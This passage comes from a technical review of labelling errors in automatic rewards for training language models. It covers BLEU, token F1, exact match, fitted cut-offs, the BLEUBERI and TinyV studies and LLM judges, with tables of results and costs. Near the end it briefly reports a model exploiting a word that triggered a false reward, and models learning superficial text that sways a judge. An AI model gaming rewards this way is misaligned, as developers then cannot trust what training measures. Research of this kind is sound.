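| HotpotQA | 66.2 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| Natural Questions | 61.8 | 67.9 | 71.8 |
| NewsQA | 55.1 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| TriviaQA | 34.2 | 62.1 | 7.5 |
| SearchQA | 65.0 | 70.3 | 4.1 |

A fixed set of labels worked best on three datasets but caused the model to collapse on two, TriviaQA and SearchQA. Gao and colleagues link the failures to the stored answers. Questions in these two datasets were matched with web pages automatically, so the marked stretch of text is more often wrong. Fresh labels avoided the collapse at this starting level, but not at every level. When the model started with only 64 stored answers, training on fresh labels raised the SQuAD score from 18.0 to 81.6 but cut the SearchQA score from 34.4 to 3.1.

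Random label errors did much less harm. On the datasets where training worked, flipping 8% of the labels made little difference to the final score. Flipping 20% could make training fail, but mainly when the starting model was weak. The researchers expect real users' errors to be more systematic than these random flips.

They also tried token F1 as a graded reward and found it no better than the binary label. In one typical case, about 85% of the F1 scores were 0 or 1, so the binary label discarded little partial credit. The scores cluster this way because the answers are short and copied from a passage. Most responses in free prose score between 0 and 1.

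*Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, replaced the program with real users, whose feedback improved the models over thousands of interactions. Simulated feedback had therefore predicted the right direction for question answering, but for eBay's star ratings it had predicted a gain that did not appear. A likely reason is that the answers were easier to judge. A user can check an answer highlighted in its passage in seconds, while a shopper has to compare two languages.

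### How often BLEU agrees with users

*BLEUBERI* makes the best modern case for an overlap metric. Before any training, Chang and colleagues measured how often BLEU and a human user chose the same response from a pair. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models, and left out ties.

| Rule for choosing a response | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
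| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The figure for the larger reward model is uncertain because both the first draft and the final version of the paper give 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results. The higher figure is more plausible, since the lower one would put the larger reward model behind the smaller one. With the higher figure, BLEU is 3.4 points behind instead of 1.4, which is still close for a method that only counts matching words.

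Part of BLEU's success comes from length. BLEU does 24.2 points better than the 50% expected from guessing, and choosing the longer response does 15.1 points better. Neither BLEU's matching of word sequences nor its penalty for short responses reached high agreement alone.

The quality of the references matters a great deal. With references from a very small model, BLEU did worse than the length rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but agreement was lower with its references than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long.

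BLEU also did poorly in mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues checked this on a larger set of 18,219 comparisons and suggest that it happens because equivalent expressions are often written differently. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and programming, so the researchers drew most of their training prompts from writing tasks.

These percentages probably overstate how well BLEU ranks responses during training. The two responses in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, and one may be clearly better. In GRPO, all the responses in a group come from the same model, so they are more alike and harder to rank. The 57% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE came from pairs of responses from the same model, though on a different task.

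### Benchmark results after training

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the graded reward in GRPO. They computed BLEU for the starting model's responses to 50,000 prompts and trained on the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores, using eight responses per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models with the smaller reward model, with random rewards, and by imitating the reference answers. The table shows averages over four benchmarks of general instruction following, with the language model GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

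| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as BLEU training | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU produced 89% of the gain from training with the reward model on the largest Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one, and it did slightly better than the reward model on Llama. Random rewards, which can improve Qwen models in mathematics, did almost nothing for the larger Qwen model here and harmed the smaller one, which rules out the explanation that any reward would have improved them.

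Anyone who can compute BLEU already has the reference answers and can train a model to imitate them directly. With one pass through the data, imitation scored lower than BLEU training on both Qwen models. With the same number of steps as BLEU training, it scored higher on both and about the same on Llama. Chang and colleagues rightly point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, because they work so differently. Even so, the benchmark averages give little reason to prefer a BLEU reward to imitation of the same references.

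Changing the references affected the result more than changing the reward did. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward, using references from different sources.

| Source of references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, partly written by people | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
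| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

With Gemini's references, the model barely improved on its starting score of 34.3. Length is a likely cause. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 tokens during training, so it often could not avoid BLEU's penalty for short responses. References from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, were nearly as useful as Claude's.

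A reference source's rate of agreement with users was a poor predictor of the trained model's score. The researchers report a correlation of 0.34 between the two and call it moderately strong, but with only five sources, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The combination of BLEU and the reward model agreed with users more often than either did alone, yet the model trained on it scored 43.9, below the 45.3 for BLEU alone.

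Chang and colleagues also report that BLEU training made responses more factual. They used an automatic tool that splits a response into claims and checks each one against web searches. The BLEU-trained model scored 89.0 on one set of questions and 54.2 on another, compared with 87.0 and 50.5 for the model trained with the reward model. The two models scored the same on a third set.

The tool checks whether claims are true but not whether they answer the question. When asked the age of the world's oldest verified living person, the BLEU-trained model identified the person as Kane Tanaka, got her birth date wrong and wrongly described her as alive in October 2023, but never gave an age. Its response still earned credit for safe claims, such as that she had seen social changes in her lifetime.

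### The human evaluation

All of these scores come from programs, so the comparison depends heavily on the human evaluation. Chang and colleagues took 120 prompts, 30 from each benchmark, and showed two annotators a response from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B and one from the version trained with the reward model. They hid which model wrote each response, randomized the order, and removed opening words that could identify the model. The BLEU-trained model began 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", and the other began 35% with "Sure!".

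The first annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. The researchers conclude that the two models are about equally good.

"At least as good" counts every tie in favour of BLEU. The second annotator, whose figure was 52.5%, preferred the reward model's version in the other 47.5% of cases, or 57 of 120. The remaining 63 cases include both wins for BLEU and ties, so BLEU won more often than it lost only if there were fewer than six ties. The first annotator preferred the reward model's version 39 times, so there BLEU won more often than it lost if there were fewer than 42 ties.

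With only 120 cases, a share of 47.5% also has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference between the models. In the 63 cases where both annotators had a clear preference, their kappa was only 0.34. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper. They hadn't helped set up the task or seen the outputs before, which makes bias less likely, but outside raters would have been more convincing.

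The evaluation rules out the kind of damage that Paulus and colleagues saw, because two readers would have noticed if BLEU training had produced broken sentences or strings of matching phrases. It supports the claim that the BLEU-trained model isn't much worse than the other model, but it doesn't show that the two are equal.

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* reports a less favourable result for traditional metrics. It used PrefBERT, a trained model that scores long free-form responses, as the reward in GRPO. In human evaluations, the resulting models' responses matched people's preferences better than those of models trained with traditional metrics. This is consistent with *BLEUBERI*, since a metric can come close to one general reward model and still do worse than a scorer built for the task. But *BLEUBERI* alone doesn't show that a learned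 reward has nothing to add.

### Why the newer results are better

Chang and colleagues credit three changes since the earlier work: stronger starting models, better references, and more stable training algorithms.

The older systems were still learning to translate or summarise, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger starting model, can already write fluent responses and mostly has to learn to produce them reliably. In one example from before this training, the model answered a request for headlines about renewable energy with a programming exercise and some Korean text. Almost any reasonable reference answer shares more words with a list of headlines than with that reply, so even a crude metric would score the headlines higher. Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen little instruction data, needed a round of imitation training before BLEU training could start.

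Better references help because a well-organised answer tends to share facts, format and key terms with other good answers to the same request, as in the world population example.

GRPO helps by comparing each response only with others to the same prompt. BLEU scores may be low for every response to a request for a poem and high for every response to a request for a definition. Subtracting the group's average score removes this difference, so the model learns which of its poems were closer to the reference without being penalised for writing a poem.

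The amount of training may also matter. The main *BLEUBERI* runs lasted 1,250 steps, and the paper lists longer training among the things it did not fully explore. In Stiennon and colleagues' selection experiment, a little optimisation for ROUGE improved summaries, but more made them worse. With BLEU training, output quality could similarly peak and then decline somewhere beyond 1,250 steps.

### Why a good ranking does not justify a cut-off

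A metric can rank responses to the same prompt well and still fail to separate good responses from bad ones when the same cut-off is used for every prompt. Two of the examples that Chang and colleagues use to show BLEU agreeing with users illustrate this.

| Request | BLEU of the response users preferred | BLEU of the other response |
|---|---|---|
| The world's population in 2000, in two languages | 0.18 | 0.10 |
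| Whether some financial advice is fraudulent, in a set format | 0.087 | 0.027 |

BLEU ranks both pairs correctly, but no single cut-off separates the preferred responses from the others. A cut-off of 0.15 accepts the better response to the first request but rejects the better response to the second, which scores 0.087. Any cut-off low enough to accept that response also accepts one that users turned down, which scores 0.10.

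The preferences also show only which of two responses users thought was better. Both may have been acceptable, or neither, and the agreement rate would be the same in each case. A developer therefore can't use that rate to decide how good a response must be to count as "good."

The choice of training prompts makes the problem worse. Training with BLEU worked best on prompts where the starting model had low scores. In an experiment with 1,000 prompts of each kind, Qwen2.5-7B's benchmark average started at 34.3 and finished as follows.

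| Training prompts | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Lowest starting BLEU | 45.3 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Medium starting BLEU | 38.8 |
| Highest starting BLEU | 33.4 |

With a fixed cut-off, the prompts in the first row are the most likely to have all eight responses labelled bad, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal. A developer who filtered responses by the cut-off and fine-tuned the model on the rest would keep mostly responses to prompts like those in the last row, where training on graded BLEU scores left the model slightly worse than before. The cut-off would remove the most useful prompts first, though this is a prediction, because no model in the study was trained on binary labels.

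Overlap metrics suit translation better than open-ended requests, which may explain why the 0-or-1 rewards of Nguyen and colleagues still worked. Good translations of a sentence share many words because they have to keep its meaning, while two good replies to an open-ended request may share very few. Their German-to-English system also started with an average sentence-level BLEU of 0.38, close enough to the cut-off of 0.5 for some translations to pass.

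## Ways to reduce the labelling errors, and their costs

A developer can reduce labelling errors by using the existing score more carefully, which mostly requires human labels, or by using a better judge of each response, which mostly requires computing time. Researchers have tested only some of these methods in training, mostly on mathematics problems.

### Choosing a cut-off from human labels

People label a few hundred of the model's own responses good or bad, and a program scores the same responses. Moving the cut-off changes the program's label for a response only when it passes that response's score, so the developer needs to try only the scores in the sample as cut-offs. For each one, the developer counts the good responses it would reject and the bad ones it would accept.

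The best cut-off depends on which error does more harm. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple rule, choosing the score at which the two error rates are closest to equal. A developer who worries more about wrong acceptances, which did the most damage in the arithmetic experiments, can give them more weight and choose a higher cut-off.

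A few hundred labels give only a rough estimate of the error rates. Suppose the sample contains 200 acceptable responses and the proxy rejects 28 of them, or 14%. The standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 200) = 0.0245, so the 95% interval is 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.0245, or about 9% to 19%. Halving its width would take 800 acceptable responses.

If 60% of the model's responses are acceptable, people have to label about 333 to find 200 acceptable ones, which also yields 133 unacceptable ones. If 90% are acceptable, 222 labels are enough, but only 22 of those responses are unacceptable. If the proxy accepts two of the 22, its true rate of wrong acceptances could be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. Von Däniken and colleagues warn about this problem for very strong and very weak systems.

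People checking exact-match labels by hand can skip the accepted answers, because exact match almost never accepts a wrong one. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, a 2026 comparison of search tools for AI agents, counted 65 exact matches among 300 answers as correct without a check, and one author read the other 235 and found 11 more correct answers. By these counts, exact match had rejected 11 of 76 correct answers, or 14%, with an interval of about 8 points either way. With a cut-off on F1, people would have to check the accepted responses too.

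Even a well-chosen cut-off gives poor labels if the score carries little information. Von Däniken and colleagues tested BLEU on English-to-German translations, with 527 expert-rated examples per system, and counted a translation as acceptable only if the experts found no mistake in it. At the cut-off that balanced the two errors, BLEU correctly labelled about 52% of the acceptable translations and 52% of the others, hardly better than chance. Its value of 1 − *a* − *b*, the share of the training signal that survives constant error rates, was therefore 0.04. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, reached about 60%, which gives a value of 0.20. The standard for an acceptable translation was strict, and BLEU might do better under a more lenient one.

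### Why the cut-off needs rechecking

The framework of von Däniken and colleagues describes a binary metric by two numbers, the chance that it accepts an acceptable response and the chance that it rejects an unacceptable one. In the notation used for training errors, these are 1 − *b* and 1 − *a*. If the metric passes a share *m* of a system's responses, the share that is really acceptable is

*q* = (*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

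With *a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.14 and a pass rate of 50%, *q* is 57%. Suppose training then makes the answers shorter without making more of them acceptable, and *b* falls to 0.05. The pass rate rises to 55%. A developer who still uses the old error rates will calculate that 63% of the answers are acceptable and report a gain of six points, although the true share is still 57%.

The theory assumes that the error rates don't depend on which system wrote the responses, but in the researchers' own data, BLEURT's balance between the two errors differed across three translation systems. They therefore estimated the rates separately for each system, and they say that a new subject area also requires new measurements. The rates vary because each is an average over many kinds of response, some easier to score than others, and each system produces a different mixture.

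A model's mixture of answers also changes during training, which can raise or lower the error rates. In the earlier example with short and explained answers, wrong rejections fell from 29% to 5% because the model had stopped explaining. But Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based mathematics checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, including 8% of those from two strong reasoning models. On general science questions, the checkers rejected more than 40%. The study compared different models rather than stages of one training run, but its results give a developer little reason to trust an error rate measured at the start of training.

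Rechecking means drawing new responses from the current model, having people label them, and recalculating both rates. Four checks of 333 responses each require 1,332 labels. That would take about six hours at the 16 seconds per item that people needed for the map queries, and longer for long prose. A sudden change in the pass rate or average length is a good reason to check early.

### F1 in place of a judge

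The clearest recent test of a fitted cut-off is in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence. The study trained a model to give answers that agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong, so that agreement would indicate correctness. During training, the model answered each question eight times. An LLM judge decided whether each answer was correct and whether each of the 28 possible pairs gave the same answer. The reward combined both kinds of judgement.

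The researchers then replaced the judge's decisions about pairs with a rule that treats two answers as the same if their token F1 reaches a cut-off. For each model family, they chose the cut-off that agreed best with the judge on training responses. The judge still decided which answers were correct. The rule puts a binary label from an overlap metric inside a training reward, but it compares two of the model's own answers rather than a response with a reference answer.

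They measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher confidence score than one it gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show how much AUROC fell on a dataset of short answers and on one of free-form sentences.

| Model family | Fitted F1 cut-off | Average AUROC, judge | Average AUROC, F1 | Loss on short answers (HotpotQA) | Loss on free-form answers (MS MARCO) |
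|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.812 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0.805 | 0.743 | 0.019 | 0.131 |
| Qwen | 0.8 | 0.868 | 0.816 | 0.018 | 0.149 |

The fitted cut-offs confirm that a value that suits one model may not suit another, even on the same questions. F1 was nearly as good as the judge on short answers. On free-form answers, however, the trained Qwen and Mistral scored lower with F1 than their untrained versions did with the judge.

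Only part of that loss came from training on worse labels, because the researchers also used F1 to compute the confidence scores afterwards. The same substitution lowered AUROC on MS MARCO by 0.096 for the untrained Qwen model and by 0.109 for the untrained Mistral model, neither of which had learned anything from F1. Much of the loss may therefore come from the measurement rather than the training.

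F1 can separate answers that mean the same thing. The trained Llama model gave the office held by the Irish politician Charles Haughey in fourteen wordings, and the judge put them all in one group. "Taoiseach (Prime Minister)" has an F1 of only about 0.2 with the version that repeats the whole question, so a cut-off of 0.5 would treat the two as different answers.

The substitution removes 28 of the 36 judge calls per question. Yu and colleagues count up to 360,000 calls for 10,000 questions. In a timed run, judging took a third of the training time.

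### Cleaner text and more reference answers

Better text clean-up takes the fewest resources of any repair. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, strict string matching couldn't parse 255 of the 1,770 outcomes. On the other 1,515, its agreement with each of two LLM judges rose to 98.2%. A parser that ignores bold type and similar formatting would therefore settle about half of the disagreements without a judge.

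Mathematics checkers also depend heavily on such details. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it should have handled.

Extra reference answers help with aliases and paraphrases that no clean-up can match. A person has to write them or check ones that a language model generates. The gains so far are small. Using five references instead of one improved BLEU's agreement with users by at most about two points over the better single sources. Gupta and Joshi also describe a training method that rewards the model's own probability of producing the reference answer. Adding equivalent answers helped that method only slightly.

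Adding references can only raise a score, so it reduces wrong rejections but risks more wrong acceptances. The developer needs to refit the cut-off afterwards.

If the stored answer is wrong, adding paraphrases of it makes the labelling errors worse. In the research Gupta and Joshi review, the only remedy that worked was checking the stored answers again. In one study, researchers collected answers that a checker had marked wrong, intending to use them as deliberately false labels, but further checking showed that 16.4% were correct.

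### Leaving uncertain responses unlabelled

A developer can also use two cut-offs, labelling responses above the upper one good and those below the lower one bad, and leaving the rest out of training. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 100 responses a 0.05 probability of being good, another 100 a probability of 0.5 and another 100 a probability of 0.95. Labelling every response at 0.5 or above good and the rest bad produces 60 errors in 300 labels, or 20%. Leaving out the middle group reduces this to 10 errors in 200 labels, or 5%, but discards a third of the data.

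Discarding examples with middling scores helps only if the labelling errors are among them, and with overlap metrics many aren't. Discarding examples with a token F1 between 0.3 and 0.7 would remove the birthday with the wrong year (0.67) and "Bergen county, New Jersey" (0.40). But "Trojans", "Autocrat" and "Deutschland" all score 0 and would still be wrongly labelled bad, and the wrong polynomial, at 0.82, would still be labelled good.

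The method looks more promising for LLM judges. In *A-TMA* (2026), a study of long-term memory in AI agents, an LLM judge and a person each rated 100 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and agreed on 80% of them. Agreement rose to 93% when "partly correct" was merged with "correct", because most disagreements were over partial credit, such as for an answer that gave the right name but left out a required detail. A developer who left out the "partly correct" answers would avoid many doubtful labels.

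*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) gave its judge a third verdict, "uncertain", but counted uncertain answers as not correct and trained no model on the labels. The training benefit of an unlabelled band is therefore still a prediction. In GRPO, leaving responses out also makes each group smaller, so more groups will have identical labels and provide no training signal.

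### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, a formula can undo their average effect. It replaces each label *R*, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, with

(*R* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

The corrected label averages 1 for an acceptable response, whose expected label is 1 − *b*, and 0 for an unacceptable response, whose expected label is *a*. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.5, a good label becomes 2.04 and a bad one −0.04. A rejection then has almost no weight, which is reasonable when half of the acceptable responses are rejected.

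This correction shifts and rescales every label in the same way, so GRPO's normalization would cancel it and leave the advantages unchanged. The published methods therefore apply the correction after normalization.

The division also magnifies chance variation, by a factor of about 2 in this example and 25 for the BLEU labels of von Däniken and colleagues. Uncertainty about the error rates makes this worse. The framework quantifies the effect for a related task, comparing two systems using 100 human ratings and 10,000 labels from a metric that is right 70% of the time. If the metric's error rates are known exactly, the smallest detectable difference is 3.3 points. If they must be estimated from the same 100 ratings, it is 12.3 points, barely better than the 13.4 points for the human ratings alone.

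Gupta and Joshi describe a correction that uses only the rate of wrong rejections, estimated during training by sending about 10% of a rule's rejections to a small checking model. When researchers added errors that depended on the answer's format, it scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real checkers, corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points with reward models whose error rates they had estimated from labelled examples.

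The correction failed when wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates. Errors that depend on style cause a similar problem. In the earlier two-style example, the proxy rejected 5% of acceptable short answers and 50% of acceptable explained ones, an average of 29%.

| Style | Really acceptable | Expected label | Corrected with average rates | Corrected with each style's own rates |
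|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 60% | 0.578 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Explained answer | 70% | 0.356 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

With average error rates, the worse style still ranks above the better one. Using separate error rates for each style corrects the order, but the developer must know in advance which styles matter and collect a labelled sample for each.

### A cheap rule followed by a small checking model

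Exact match and similar rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so a developer can keep their acceptances and pay to recheck only their rejections. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *TinyV*. A rule-based checker labels each answer first. If it rejects the answer, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters checks the response against the question and the reference answer, and can overrule the rejection.

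To create training data for the checking model, the researchers had two larger language models label real rejections as right or wrong. One of the two also generated extra cases, such as correct answers in an unusual notation. This produced 638,000 examples, of which the researchers used 159,000. Once trained, the checking model added only 6% to training time.

Labelling with the larger language models instead of the rule also made more of the training questions useful to GRPO. Early in training, the rule marked no response as correct for about 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the larger models.

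Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 questions known to cause wrong rejections. They tested both models on 250 questions whose answers are hard for a rule to check, and on three standard mathematics tests.

| Model | Test | Rule alone | Rule and TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers that are hard to check | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of three standard tests | 49.5% | 49.7% |
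| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answers that are hard to check | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of three standard tests | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Across all four tests, the average gains were 2.6 and 2.8 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, almost all of the gain came from answers that are hard to check, and scores on the standard tests barely changed. Those scores may understate the benefit, because they came from a rule-based checker, which would reject some of the correct answers that TinyV had encouraged. However, the choice of training questions favoured TinyV.

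Huang and colleagues used a similar arrangement, in which the checker was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with no special training. This arrangement raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and added 25.7% to training time. On general science questions, where the rule missed more than half of the correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

A second check of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it may add wrong acceptances but can't remove any. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. A developer who adapts the method to free text should use exact match as the first check rather than an F1 cut-off. An F1 cut-off would accept the birthday with the wrong year, and that answer would never reach the checking model.

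### An LLM judge as the labeller

The most thorough fix is to have an LLM judge label every response. The search agent of Wan and colleagues improved with a reward from such a judge. Several audits have compared LLM judges with people, including *A-TMA*; *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*; *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses; and *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of combining answers from several models.

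| Audit | Answers checked by people | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, mathematics and science | 1,000 | – | 0.93 |
| *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, difficult exam questions | 124 | 96.8% | – |
| *LongDS-Bench* | 450 | 93.1% | 0.86 |
| *A-TMA*, pass or fail | 100 | 93.0% | 0.85 |
| *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* | 60 | 83.3% | 0.645 |

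Most of these figures are much better than the kappa of 0.40 to 0.48 that ROUGE-L reached in the 900-answer audit, though the tasks differ. The exception is the judge in the last row, which accepted none of the 34 incorrect answers but rejected 10 of the 26 correct ones. All ten were paraphrases, aliases or equivalent units, which overlap metrics also wrongly reject. With only 26 correct answers, the true rate of wrongly rejecting them could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but the result shows that an LLM judge can still reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

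A judge can also agree with people on most answers and still reject many correct ones. *LongDS-Bench* checked 225 answers its judge had accepted and 225 it had rejected. People disagreed with 22 of the acceptances and 9 of the rejections, so the judge rejected 4% of the correct answers in this sample. If a judge accepted only 20% of answers in use, and its acceptances and rejections were as reliable as in this sample, it would reject about 15% of the correct ones.

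The cost of using a language model as the judge depends on the number of calls. Training on 10,000 questions with eight responses each takes 80,000 judgments per pass through the data. At 500 tokens each, that is 40 million tokens, which cost 40 times the judge's price per million. Running an open model avoids this charge but takes up hardware that could be used for training. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, two open judges with 31 and 120 billion parameters agreed on 94.4% of a sample of responses. Leaving out each judge's own answers hardly changed its agreement with string matching, so neither seemed to favour its own answers.

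A developer can also use an accurate labeller for only some of the training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, a model that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed when every tenth step had correct labels. Preventing a collapse required correct labels on every second step, and even then the model kept using the word that triggered the false reward.

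Superficial text in a response can sway an LLM judge, and training can teach a model to produce such text, so a judge's accuracy on stored responses poorly predicts how well it will work as a reward. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small checking model, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule had missed, up from 49%. But training a model with it as the reward gained only 0.6 points over using the rule alone, compared with 2.3 points for the checker without fine-tuning.

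Another objection is that the judge's instructions can be vague. If a prompt asks only whether a response "matches" the reference answer, the judge has to decide whether a true addition counts as a mismatch. That choice made a large difference in the 900-answer audit, where the same judge rejected over half of the acceptable answers under a faithfulness standard and about an eighth under a factual one. The stricter prompt in the audit was explicit, but a judge given a vague prompt could apply either standard.

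The remedy is to write the rules into the judge's prompt and test them on the labelled sample. For most questions, the judge should accept true details that the reference lacks and reject contradictions. The rules should also cover borderline cases, such as rounded values, hedged ranges and answers that include too much. The reviewer in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* rejected all three, but another developer might reasonably accept rounded values.

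### The repairs compared

The table runs roughly from the cheapest repair to the most expensive.

| Repair | Cost | Error it reduces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better parsing and clean-up | A few lines of code | Wrong rejections over format | Would settle about half of one string matcher's disagreements with LLM judges; no training test |
| Cut-off fitted to human labels | About 300 labels, and as many again at each recheck | Either error, usually at the expense of the other | Best cut-offs differ between models and datasets; Yu and colleagues trained with fitted cut-offs, but only to compare a model's own answers |
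| Unlabelled middle band | Labels to fit two cut-offs, and the discarded responses | Both errors on borderline responses | Judges' errors cluster there in one small audit; no training test |
| Correction for known error rates | A labelled sample, or a checking model for about 10% of rejections | The average effect of both errors, but not a bias against one style | Gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards and up to 6.7 with reward models |
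| More or better reference answers | Writing and checking them | Wrong rejections of paraphrases and aliases | Small gains in BLEU's agreement with users; a slight gain in one training method |
| Rule, then a small checking model | 6% to 26% more training time, and training data for TinyV | Wrong rejections | Average gains of 2.3 to 2.8 points in mathematics |
| LLM judge for every response | One call per response | Both errors | Kappa of 0.85 or more in three of four audits; better results than an F1 reward for one search agent |
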